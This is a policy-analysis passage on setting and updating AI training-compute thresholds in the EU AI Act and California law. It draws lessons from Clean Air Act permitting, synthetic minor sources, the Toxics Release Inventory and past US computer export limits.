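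Doubling the limit removes ten of the sixteen models, and halving it adds nine. The number of companies changes less, because the largest developers have several models on the list. The limit would therefore be easier to choose for a law that places its main duties on companies than for one that requires work on every model.

In EPA's table, raising the limit fourfold, from 25,000 tons to 100,000, removes 38% of the facilities and very little of the emissions. Raising the AI limit fourfold, from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, removes 76% of the models, and nobody knows what share of the danger goes with them. EPA also found that most facilities were either well above or well below 25,000 tons, so a modest error in the limit would have changed little. The AI models are bunched together, probably because many developers were trying to match GPT-4 with similar budgets.

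Of the 25 models, 19 lie within a factor of 2.2 of the chosen limit, and 2.2 is also the average error factor when Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. Some of the estimates are more accurate than that, but a few wrong ones could easily change the count by four or five.

The eight models without estimates, all from OpenAI and Google, matter even more. They include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all eight used more than 3.8 × 10^25, that is the limit that would catch sixteen models, and it is nearly twice the staff's figure. The legislature could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to report their compute before it sets the number, much as EPA collected emissions data before designing climate rules.

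The staff could also look for a gap in the list and put the limit there. The widest gap starting below 10^26 runs from 6.4 × 10^25 to Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, so it contains 10^26. That made 10^26 a stable choice in mid-2025, but it would have covered only two models with estimates. The list has no meaningful gap near the target of fifteen.

If the bunching is unavoidable, the law can at least reduce the harm from a mistake near the limit. EPA did this by letting a facility stop reporting only after five years below 25,000 tons or three years below 15,000, so a plant that hovered around the limit didn't keep entering and leaving the program. Such an exit rule would do little for AI, because a training run happens once and its total compute never falls. A lighter duty below the main limit serves the same purpose. The staff's draft requires a short notice from 10^25 FLOP and the full duties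 from 2 × 10^25, so a developer whose model lands just under the main limit still appears on the regulator's list.

This leaves GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 only 5% above the main limit, so their developers could fall on either side of it depending on whether the law counts a few failed runs or the computing used to generate training text.

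## Defining what counts towards the total, and how firms stay under the limit

The law must define what counts towards a threshold of 100 tons or 10^25 FLOP before anyone can tell whom it covers. Air regulators have fought over their definitions since the 1970s, and changing a definition has sometimes affected a threshold's coverage more than changing the number would have.

### Whether a plant's filters count

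Clean Air Act permits depend on a plant's potential to emit. In June 1978, EPA defined this potential very broadly, assuming that a plant ran at full capacity without its built-in pollution controls. If a plant produced 5,000 tons of dust a year and caught 99% of it in filters, it would release 50 tons, but EPA would have counted 5,000.

In *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this reading. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted plants to get a permit before releasing major amounts of pollution, so the calculation must assume that built-in controls will work as reasonably expected. They also sent back a 50-ton exemption that EPA had added after its broad count covered too many plants. The change in counting alone took the plant in the example from 50 times the 100-ton limit to half of it.

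Counting the controls rewards owners for installing them, but it also makes the total depend on how well the controls work. If the filters catch 97% of the dust instead of 99%, the plant releases 150 tons and may need a permit.

### Who must be able to enforce a cap

The count still assumes that a plant runs all year unless a binding limit prevents it. For years EPA accepted only "federally enforceable" limits, which EPA and private citizens could enforce, not just the state. If a county permit held a factory to one shift a day and only the county could enforce it, EPA counted the emissions from all three shifts.

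The Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute challenged this in *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a case about toxic air pollutants. In July 1995 the court held that EPA had failed to justify disregarding other controls, according to the summary in ELR's *National Mining Ass'n v. EPA* (1995). Later that year the D.C. Circuit (1995) struck down a similar requirement in other EPA rules in a brief judgment. EPA has since accepted state and local limits if they work in practice.

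The industry groups had a fair argument, since state and local agencies write most of these permits and inspect most of the plants. But a state that wants a factory's jobs might not enforce the cap it wrote, and if nobody else can enforce it, the neighbors have no remedy.

### Which units make up one plant

An owner could also stay below a limit by dividing one plant into several small ones. EPA therefore counted everything on adjoining land under common control together. In *Alabama Power*, the D.C. Circuit told EPA to keep to the statute's terms, "building, structure, facility, or installation", but allowed it to treat a whole plant as one facility if this made a "common sense industrial grouping".

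For toxic air pollutants, EPA adds up emissions from the entire site, whatever industries it contains. The mining association and General Electric challenged this in the 1995 case, but the court upheld EPA's definition of a major source. If a paint shop and a chemical unit on the same site each release six tons of the same toxic solvent, neither reaches the 10-ton limit alone, but the site exceeds it with a total of 12 tons.

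The court in *Alabama Power* held that dust blown from roads, yards and open pits counts towards the permit limits only where EPA has issued a rule to include it. A mine can therefore emit a lot of dust and remain a minor source.

How long equipment stays on a site can also affect whether it needs a permit. xAI, the developer of Grok, ran dozens of gas turbines at its data center in South Memphis without Clean Air Act permits. It argued that it needed permits only if the turbines stayed for more than a year, and local health officials agreed. Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, reports that a rule EPA finalized in January 2026 seems to support the objections of environmental groups.

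### Synthetic minor sources

Because the count assumes non-stop operation, many owners of plants that could exceed the limit voluntarily accept an enforceable cap below it. Such a plant is called a synthetic minor source. For example, a plant with the potential to emit 150 tons might accept a permit that holds it to 95. The permit can limit emissions, output, or how the plant operates, such as its hours, fuel or required control equipment.

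*EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, counted 27,498 synthetic minors in 2019, compared with 12,282 major sources, the plants that face the full rules. Oil and gas sites and asphalt plants were the largest groups of synthetic minors. Landlords of residential buildings held 725 synthetic-minor permits, presumably for boilers that would exceed a limit only if they ran at full capacity all year.

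For such a landlord, the cap corrects an overcount. The boiler was never going to run all 8,760 hours of the year, so capping it at 4,000 changes only the paperwork. But at a gas field or a factory, the cap may be all that keeps a large polluter below the threshold, so it matters whether anyone can check compliance.

Under EPA's guidance, such a permit should have a technically accurate limit, a period over which to measure emissions, and a method for checking compliance. If the period is a calendar year, a plant can emit 95 tons between July and December and another 95 between January and June and still meet a 100-ton cap, despite releasing 190 tons in 12 months. EPA therefore wants annual limits to cover any 12 months in a row.

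The EPA Office of Inspector General examined 30 permits at 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 23 departed from this guidance. The permits contained 523 limits. The auditors could not find adequate support for the figures behind 96 of them, and 55 lacked enough monitoring to show that control equipment worked as assumed. Another 26, all in Oklahoma, did not specify how to determine compliance, so a site that exceeds its cap under one estimation method can switch to one that gives a lower estimate.

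Several permits were based on the unsupported assumption that a burner destroyed at least 95% of the fumes sent to it. If the burner destroys 95%, a site that produces 1,900 tons of fumes releases 95 tons and counts as a minor source. At 90%, the site releases 190 tons, twice as much, and should be a major source, but nobody would notice without a test.

The sample was small, and the auditors did not show that any of the 16 sites had exceeded a major-source limit. Both states had inspected every site on schedule. The weakness was in the permits, which EPA did not routinely review. Staff in one regional office told the auditors that overseeing minor sources wasn't part of their job.

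EPA wants states to list the synthetic minors capped at 80% or more of a major-source limit and to inspect them at least every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024) found that neither Texas nor the air district for greater Los Angeles had identified these plants. The auditors found 18 likely ones in Texas, 11 of which the state had not visited in six years, and 109 in the Los Angeles district, 27 of which the district had not visited. Texas replied that no statute or regulation required it to track them, and EPA's strategy document is explicitly non-binding.

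Neighbors can sometimes do the checking if they see the draft permit. The 2021 audit found that Oklahoma gave the public no chance to comment on certain synthetic minor permits, although EPA's regulations require one. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposal signed in July, would revise those regulations. According to ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*, the affected programs include synthetic minors.

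### "Once in, always in"

A plant is a major source of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons a year of several combined. Major sources must meet strict technology standards, which can push their emissions far below those limits. Regulators then have to decide whether a plant in this position may accept a cap on its emissions and stop being regulated as a major source.

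Under a May 1995 EPA policy memo that became known as "once in, always in", a plant that was major when it first had to comply with a standard stayed under that standard for good. EPA worried that plants would otherwise let their emissions rise again. For example, if a standard made a plant cut its solvent emissions from 60 tons to three, and the plant could then leave the standard by accepting a cap of 9.9 tons, it could run its controls less and lawfully triple its emissions. But the policy gave plants less reason to switch to a harmless solvent, because a plant that did so kept all its monitoring and reporting duties.

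EPA withdrew the memo in January 2018, arguing that the Act's definition of a major source contains no such time limit, and wrote its new position into a regulation in November 2020. In September 2024, under President Biden, it restored part of the old policy for plants covered by standards for seven persistent pollutants, including mercury and dioxins. Congress canceled that rule in 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent regulations by simple majority and bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation.

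Limits on training compute avoid most of this dispute, because a total of past operations can't fall. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all development by the same company after the start of the main training run as part of the same model, so further training adds to its total. The stricter rules can still stop applying for other reasons. If the Commission has designated a model that is below the threshold, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. In California, a developer leaves the heavier tier if its yearly revenue falls far enough.

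### Real and paper reductions

Economists look for avoidance by counting firms on each side of a limit. If no firms adjust to stay under it, the number of firms should change smoothly with size. A cluster just below the limit and a gap just above it suggest that some firms have adjusted.

Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found signs that some American hog farmers kept their herds below 2,500 grown pigs to avoid stricter federal manure rules. A smaller herd produces less manure, but if a relative raises the other pigs nearby, the local river gets as much as before, and a study of farm sizes can't rule that out.

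In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found a similar pattern among cars. The American tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps, and unusually many models fell just on the lower-tax side of a step. Carmakers had an incentive to add a tenth of a mile per gallon only where it saved tax, so the improvement was real but tiny.

A pile-up just below a limit can also come from false figures. Chinese cities once earned credit for each "blue sky day", when their air pollution index was 100 or lower. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested the cities' own reports from 2001 to 2010 for a jump at 100. About half of the cities had reported suspicious particulate readings, which tended to fall on days when manipulation was hardest to detect. These reports came from local governments, not firms, but plants that calculate their own emissions have the same incentive to misreport.

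The case of Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of wood panels, shows how much a firm can gain by understating its emissions. Stensvaag, in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, draws on a 1993 newspaper account of 11 plants the company built in eight states in the 1980s. State officials said it had deliberately understated their pollution, often by thousands of tons a year, to avoid PSD review. In 1990 Georgia's technicians measured 1,500 tons of organic fumes a year at one plant, more than six times what the company had stated. International Paper, which applied to build a similar Georgia plant at the same time, described its emissions accurately and started a year later. Louisiana-Pacific paid $11.1 million, then the largest civil penalty under the Act, and said this would not affect its earnings.

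A related problem later arose at wood-pellet plants. The 2021 audit describes a study of 21 of them by the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit. Most such plants held permits as synthetic minors, often with only a blanket promise to emit less than 249 tons of organic fumes a year, one ton under the PSD limit. Seven of the 21 had broken their permit limits. EPA staff attributed part of the trouble to a lack of knowledge, since the industry was new and the standard emission estimates were unproven. A federal court had already ruled in 1988, in another case against Louisiana-Pacific, that blanket limits are unenforceable in practice.

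A chart of permitted emissions would show all these plants at 249 tons, whether they had good filters and honest estimates or wrong estimates, so Georgia could tell them apart only by measuring their actual emissions.

### What "cumulative" training compute includes

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. The Act's preamble says this includes activities such as pre-training (the long first run on a large body of text), synthetic data generation (using the same model or another to write training material) and fine-tuning (the shorter training that follows the main run).

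The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain what counts towards the total. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing it. A developer generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, and always counts computing that directly changes its weights. The Commission excludes safety testing and other diagnostic work. It also excludes exploratory research and failed experiments, reasoning that these improve a model only through what people learn from them.

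If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing used to generate all 100 towards the total. If the whole experiment fails and the developer throws the data away, it counts none of that computing. The computing used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count either, since a developer often can't tell such data from other public text.

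The Commission uses a narrower count for a lower threshold, including only the computing that directly changed the weights. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission can make exceptions, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

Erben and colleagues proposed a shorter list of what counts towards the 10^25 threshold. They would count only computing that updates the final model's weights or creates material useful only for training that model. Like the Commission, they would exclude discarded runs, but they would also exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data. They argue that a developer could buy such data instead, and that an auditor could hardly tell where it came from. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble suggests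 counting synthetic data generation.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly everything a project consumes, including abandoned runs. They criticize guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, for leaving out discarded branches, which they think lets developers omit large parts of the work. They would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers needn't worry that safety work will push them over a limit. Erben and colleagues oppose such an exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the line between safety work and capability work is often unclear.

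The table applies the three approaches to one invented model. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute used | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning for usefulness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Training only to refuse criminal requests | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
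| Generating unpublished, reusable training text | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Abandoned and exploratory runs | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Safety testing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 16.3 |

The model is above the threshold on two of the three counts and below it on the third. California's statute doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs, so a developer near 10^26 has less guidance in California than in the EU.

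The argument for the Commission's list is that it tracks what went into the finished model, whereas a laboratory's failed experiments mostly reflect how it does research. Casper and colleagues make a good point in reply, that a narrower list gives developers more to gain by shifting work into exempt categories. They propose that developers file itemized reports, much as companies file accounts, and justify each exemption. This seems useful whichever list a regulator adopts, because the reports would show how large the exempt items are. No list will be complete, and developers can gain capability in ways that a count of training compute misses.

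### When a modified model becomes a new one

When a company trains an existing model further, the European Commission generally treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. In that case, if the original counted as a model with systemic risk, the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

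Oddly, for large models the rule sets a lower threshold for companies that don't know how much compute the original model took to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that modifies it reaches the threshold once it uses about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it applies a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24, or just over a quarter as much. This gives companies a reason to find out the figure, which may be good, but the difference has little to do with risk.

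### One count made two ways

After choosing what to include, a developer still has to count it. The Commission describes two methods and lets developers use either one, or another method. The first starts from the machines:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The second method uses the estimate from the opening section:

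compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published unusually full details about it. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training took about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the count by machine, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, which is about 78 days on the 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips it used. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual number format, and Meta put its utilisation at around 40%. Multiplying 30.84 million hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed and 0.4 gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

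The two results differ by about 16%, which is a good match. But utilisation is the uncertain figure in the machine count. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, so an outsider who knew everything except Meta's utilisation could estimate the total at anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25.

The two methods agree less closely for other models. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission requires only that a developer's estimate be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's own best judgment. Suppose one method gives 0.9 × 10^25 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, and the true figure is about midway between them. Both estimates are within the margin, so the developer can report the one below the threshold. Oklahoma's gas permits allowed the same choice when they didn't specify a method.

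Erben and colleagues would close this gap by requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 1.06 × 10^25 and over the threshold. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 1.05 × 10^25. The inconsistency hardly matters here, but an actual rule would have to specify one mean.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This saves paperwork and is harmless for a model at 5 × 10^25. For the invented model in the table, it could leave out the activities that determine whether the total exceeds the limit.

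To check the declared figure, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask cloud companies about their customers' use, keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and look closely at models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They add that the AI Act may not give the Commission power to demand the cloud companies' records. Without those records, the regulator depends largely on figures that only the developer can see, as Georgia did until its technicians measured the fumes.

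### Clustering under the AI limits

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which the previous section used to choose a limit, allows a rough test for avoidance. Six of the 25 models with compute estimates were trained with an estimated 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Developers trying to avoid the threshold would have used slightly less compute. But all of these models predate August 2025, when the EU's duties for such models began to apply, and the list does not cover smaller models in enough detail to show whether others clustered just below the threshold.

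If firms were avoiding the 10^26 threshold, there would probably be a group of models just below it, at perhaps 8 or 9 × 10^25 operations. The list has no such group, but firms may have had little reason to avoid the threshold, because the laws that now use it came later and President Biden's order required only reports. Avoidance is also unlikely to explain the slower growth of the largest training runs since then, because those runs were already well above every threshold.

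Even if models did cluster, the clustering could easily be hidden in public data. Given the average error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, a model trained with exactly 9 × 10^25 operations could be listed anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

A synthetic minor holds a permit, so air regulators can look up the plants just below the limit, even if Texas did not. By contrast, an AI developer that finishes training a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, the developer is expected to track its own total, and the Commission can request its technical documentation, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask.

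## Updating the number as training becomes more efficient

A developer's compute total never falls, but what developers can achieve with a given total changes every year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that suits the models of 2025 will be wrong by 2028, even if drafters have settled which operations count. It will be too high if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, and too low if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

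### The threshold that keeps capability constant

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find cleaner data, better model designs or better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, this threshold keeps covering that capability:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since it was set. The value of g is hard to estimate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the published estimates between 3 and 60, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. The table uses a C0 of 10^26 FLOP.

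| Years since the law passed | Threshold if g = 3 | Threshold if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A regulator could still enforce a threshold of about 4 × 10^24 operations. A thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second, like those in the opening section's example, would take about three months to reach it, and a thousand chips are hard to hide. A single chip would reach a threshold of about 5 × 10^20 in 11 days. If 10^25 operations cost $7 million, as Erben and colleagues estimate, that run would cost a little over $300. Barnett expects that governments could no longer control AI by counting compute if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

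The low end of the range is based on more years of data. The 2024 study compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. That rate may not hold for programming or biology. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can match the larger model on one test with very little compute and still be weaker at other tasks, so an estimate of efficiency gains based on a few tests may be too high.

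Better evidence would be expensive, because researchers measure an improvement by training the same model with and without it, and at the frontier each run costs millions. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for such experiments. Without them, an error in g compounds every year. If staff assume that g is 3 when it is really 4, their threshold will be 2.4 times too high after three years.

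DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with the leading models of its day but was trained with only about a third of the computation that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP specifies. It has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

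Lowering the number can bring old models over the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2023, and a law lowers its threshold from 2 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2026. The old model would then exceed the threshold, although at g = 3 a developer could match it in mid-2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues mention that a condition on a model's development date could fix this, but warn that it would make the rules much more complicated. Such a condition could hold each model to the threshold for the year its training began.

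### Larger training runs pull the other way

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. More chips, faster chips and longer runs contributed about equally. If total growth was 4.5-fold a year, each factor grew about 1.65-fold. Run length can't keep growing for much longer, because most runs now last two to four months and Erben and colleagues doubt that any will ever exceed a year. Further growth depends mostly on buying more chips.

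If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a fixed threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run will be a hundredth of the largest run about 18 months later, when many more developers can afford to cross it. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates up to August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. That range is too wide to plan staffing, but even its low end is above the 10 to 20 models they think a regulator should cover.

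Developers have mostly used the compute saved by better algorithms to train larger models, not to shrink training runs. As a result, a fixed threshold covers some models it should exclude and misses others it should cover. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes an official account of both problems with the EU threshold, according to which many models are probably above it, while DeepSeek reached the frontier with less compute.

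### Three yearly reviews of the fifteen-model law

The hypothetical legislature in "Choosing the number" wanted to cover about fifteen models and set its main threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, with a brief notice required from 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the main threshold would change over three yearly reviews. Two columns hold capability constant, and the other two hold the number of covered models constant, assuming the fifteenth-largest training run grows as fast as the largest.

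| Review | Same capability, g = 3 | Same capability, g = 60 | Same number of models, runs grow 4.5-fold a year | Same number of models, runs double each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (start) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Mid-2026 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Mid-2027 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Mid-2028 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

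In the 2026 review, the staff pick a reference model trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and look for the new model that matches it across a broad set of tests with the least training compute. If that model used 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, g was 3, and they lower the threshold to that figure. But developers only had to report models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, so nobody had to tell the staff about that model. A law that aims to hold capability constant has to lower its notice threshold before its main one.

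Holding the number of models constant is easier. The staff rank the models in their notices and put the threshold just under the fifteenth. If runs grew 4.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 9 × 10^25, and 14 of the original 16 models would drop out, leaving Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The legislature must then decide whether the 14 keep their duties, much as EPA had to decide with factories under "once in, always in". If they do, up to fifteen more models a year join the list and the regulator's workload grows. If they don't, their developers can stop reporting incidents with models that millions of people may still use.

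The largest known training runs hardly grew between mid-2025 and September 2026, so the column that assumes doubling may be closer to what happened. Under that assumption, six of the original models would still be covered.

At the 2027 review, the staff can check the previous year's decision. If training runs grew more slowly than they assumed, the register will list eight models instead of fifteen, and they can correct the threshold at once. A mistake about g is much harder to spot, because the evidence would be a dangerous model that nobody had to report.

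At the 2028 review, with g = 3, the two aims require thresholds about 2,500 times apart. Holding capability constant gives 7.4 × 10^23, which is close to the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Imposing full duties at that level would cover much of the industry. A compromise at the geometric mean doesn't help, since that is 3.7 × 10^25, not far from the law's original threshold.

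Two thresholds that move in opposite directions would work better than one compromise. The threshold for outside evaluation could rise with the largest runs, to protect the staff's time, while the threshold for a notice and a basic set of safety tests falls as training becomes more efficient. Even this fails if g is anywhere near 60, because after three years the lower threshold would cover people training models at home.

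### How EPA changes the limits of the Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a public register of the toxic chemicals that factories release. A factory with at least ten employees must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

The act lets EPA replace these limits only if the new limit still obtains reports on a "substantial majority" of total releases of the chemical at the facilities the program covers. Suppose 20 plants release a total of 1,000 pounds of a solvent, and the five largest users release 850 of them. A higher limit that still covers those five would capture 85% of releases and would probably pass. A limit that covers only plants releasing a combined 450 pounds would fail. The act sets no percentage, so cases in between are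 a matter of judgment. Lowering a limit can only add reports, so the condition mainly restricts raising it.

EPA used the power in October 1999 for chemicals that stay in the environment and build up in living things. It cut the limit to 100 pounds for some, to 10 pounds for the most persistent, including mercury, and to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The 25,000-pound limit was more than 100 million times the new one for dioxins. In January 2001 EPA lowered the limit for lead to 100 pounds. Both rules changed the number for one kind of chemical and left the rest of the program alone. An AI regulator could do the same for biological models.

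In December 2006 EPA instead loosened its reporting rules. It kept the main limits but let many more factories file a short form that left out the amounts released. Previously a factory could use the form if it produced no more than 500 pounds of a chemical as waste in a year. EPA raised that to 5,000 pounds, of which the factory could release up to 2,000. It estimated that the register would lose detail on less than 1% of the pounds released. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that many communities would lose detailed information about the factories near them. Twelve states sued, and in March 2009 Congress reversed the change in a spending law.

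EPA's change affected only a tiny share of releases by weight, and it easily met a legal test based on the majority of releases. Its critics cared about whether people could look up a nearby plant, which the test didn't measure and therefore didn't protect.

Congress itself set the next important threshold in December 2019, when it added PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick coatings and firefighting foam, at 100 pounds. It also told EPA to decide within five years whether to revise that limit. Only about 40 factories reported for the first year. The threshold was low enough, but one reason for the few reports was an older exemption that let companies ignore a chemical making up less than 1% of a mixture. EPA removed that exemption for PFAS in October 2023.

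An AI statute could include a similar power, but it would need to replace pounds released with another quantity. Under a law meant to track the frontier, any new threshold might have to still cover nearly all models that score within a year's progress of the best one. Under a law meant to address danger, it might have to cover every model known to pass a named set of tests for dangerous abilities. To apply either condition, regulators would need information about models below the threshold, as EPA does about small factories, so a low notice threshold would be useful here too.

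### How the US raised its computer export limits

The American limits on exporting fast computers are the closest precedent for a threshold that growth in computing overtook, and they also show how a measure can become obsolete. From 1996, companies needed a license to sell a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. In 1997, after American machines reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress required the president to report to it before raising the limit and to wait 180 days before the change took effect.

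Ordinary computers were improving faster than that procedure allowed for. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was powerful enough to fall under the controls, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. In July of that year President Clinton announced that the limit would rise to 6,500. Four more announcements had followed by January 2002, when President Bush raised the limit to 190,000, or 95 times the 1996 figure, which is roughly a doubling every year. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

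The measure itself failed because it rated single machines, and buyers had learned to link many cheap ones into a cluster that did the same work. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with a different measure of peak performance.

Seymour Goodman and colleagues, who advised the government in 1995, had explained when such a limit could work. It had to be above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that dangerous uses required. When ordinary machines become fast enough for the dangerous uses, no limit can meet both conditions. For training compute, the lower bound is the amount someone can use without a regulator noticing, and the upper bound is the amount needed to train a dangerous model. Cheaper chips raise the lower bound, and better algorithms reduce the upper one. At g = 3 the gap might last for years, but at g = 60 it would close quickly.

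A waiting period like the one Congress set in 1997 would also be a bigger problem for AI, because at 4.5-fold annual growth the largest training run roughly doubles in 180 days.

### Six ways to change the number

| Who or what changes it | Speed | Certainty for developers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature alone | Usually years | High until a bill appears | Elected members vote |
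| The legislature, with an official's yearly advice | A year or more after the advice | High, with early warning | Elected members vote on public advice |
| An agency, if it meets a legal test | Months to a few years | Moderate, since the test limits the range | Courts can enforce the test |
| A formula tied to the largest run | Immediate | Low, since a rival's run can move it | Nobody decides, so nobody answers for it |
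| Scheduled expert review | Every six or twelve months | Moderate: known dates, unknown result | Depends on who signs the decision |
| A sunset date | Fixed in the statute | Low as the date approaches | High if members vote, none if they don't |

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. If legislators acted on the advice immediately, a bill signed in the fall of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the largest training runs could be four or five times larger, and training three times more efficient, than when the department made its recommendations. The department could allow for this by recommending thresholds for several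 future years instead of a single threshold.

The Toxics Release Inventory suggests that giving an agency the power to change thresholds, subject to a test, works well for lowering them for particular substances, and that people fight over attempts to weaken reporting. An agency may also not use the power. In the Tailoring Rule, EPA promised to consider lower thresholds, but it never lowered them.

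A formula could update the threshold automatically. Erben and colleagues consider setting it one order of magnitude below the largest known run, but warn that developers couldn't plan, that leading laboratories might disclose or hide runs to move the number, and that the formula ignores improvements in efficiency. Basing the formula on several runs would give any one company much less influence. Removing Grok-3 from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would cut a limit based on the largest run by two-thirds, but a limit set at two-fifths of the fifth-largest run would be 2 × 10^25 either way. Any such formula would still move with the frontier, so it wouldn't suit a law about a fixed level of danger.

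In their summary, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, considering the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence on efficiency. Later in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, because its staff would build up expertise and could react to a breakthrough. They admit that this would leave developers less sure of their legal position. A training run lasts two to six months, so the threshold could change while one is under way. They propose that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds. A simpler protection would be to apply whichever threshold was in force when the main training run began.

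A threshold can become outdated between reviews. If frontier training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold meant to track them that is correct at one yearly review will be 4.5 times too low by the next. Setting it for the middle of the year instead makes it about 2.1 times too high at the start and 2.1 times too low at the end. With two reviews a year, the same approach reduces each error to a factor of about 1.5.

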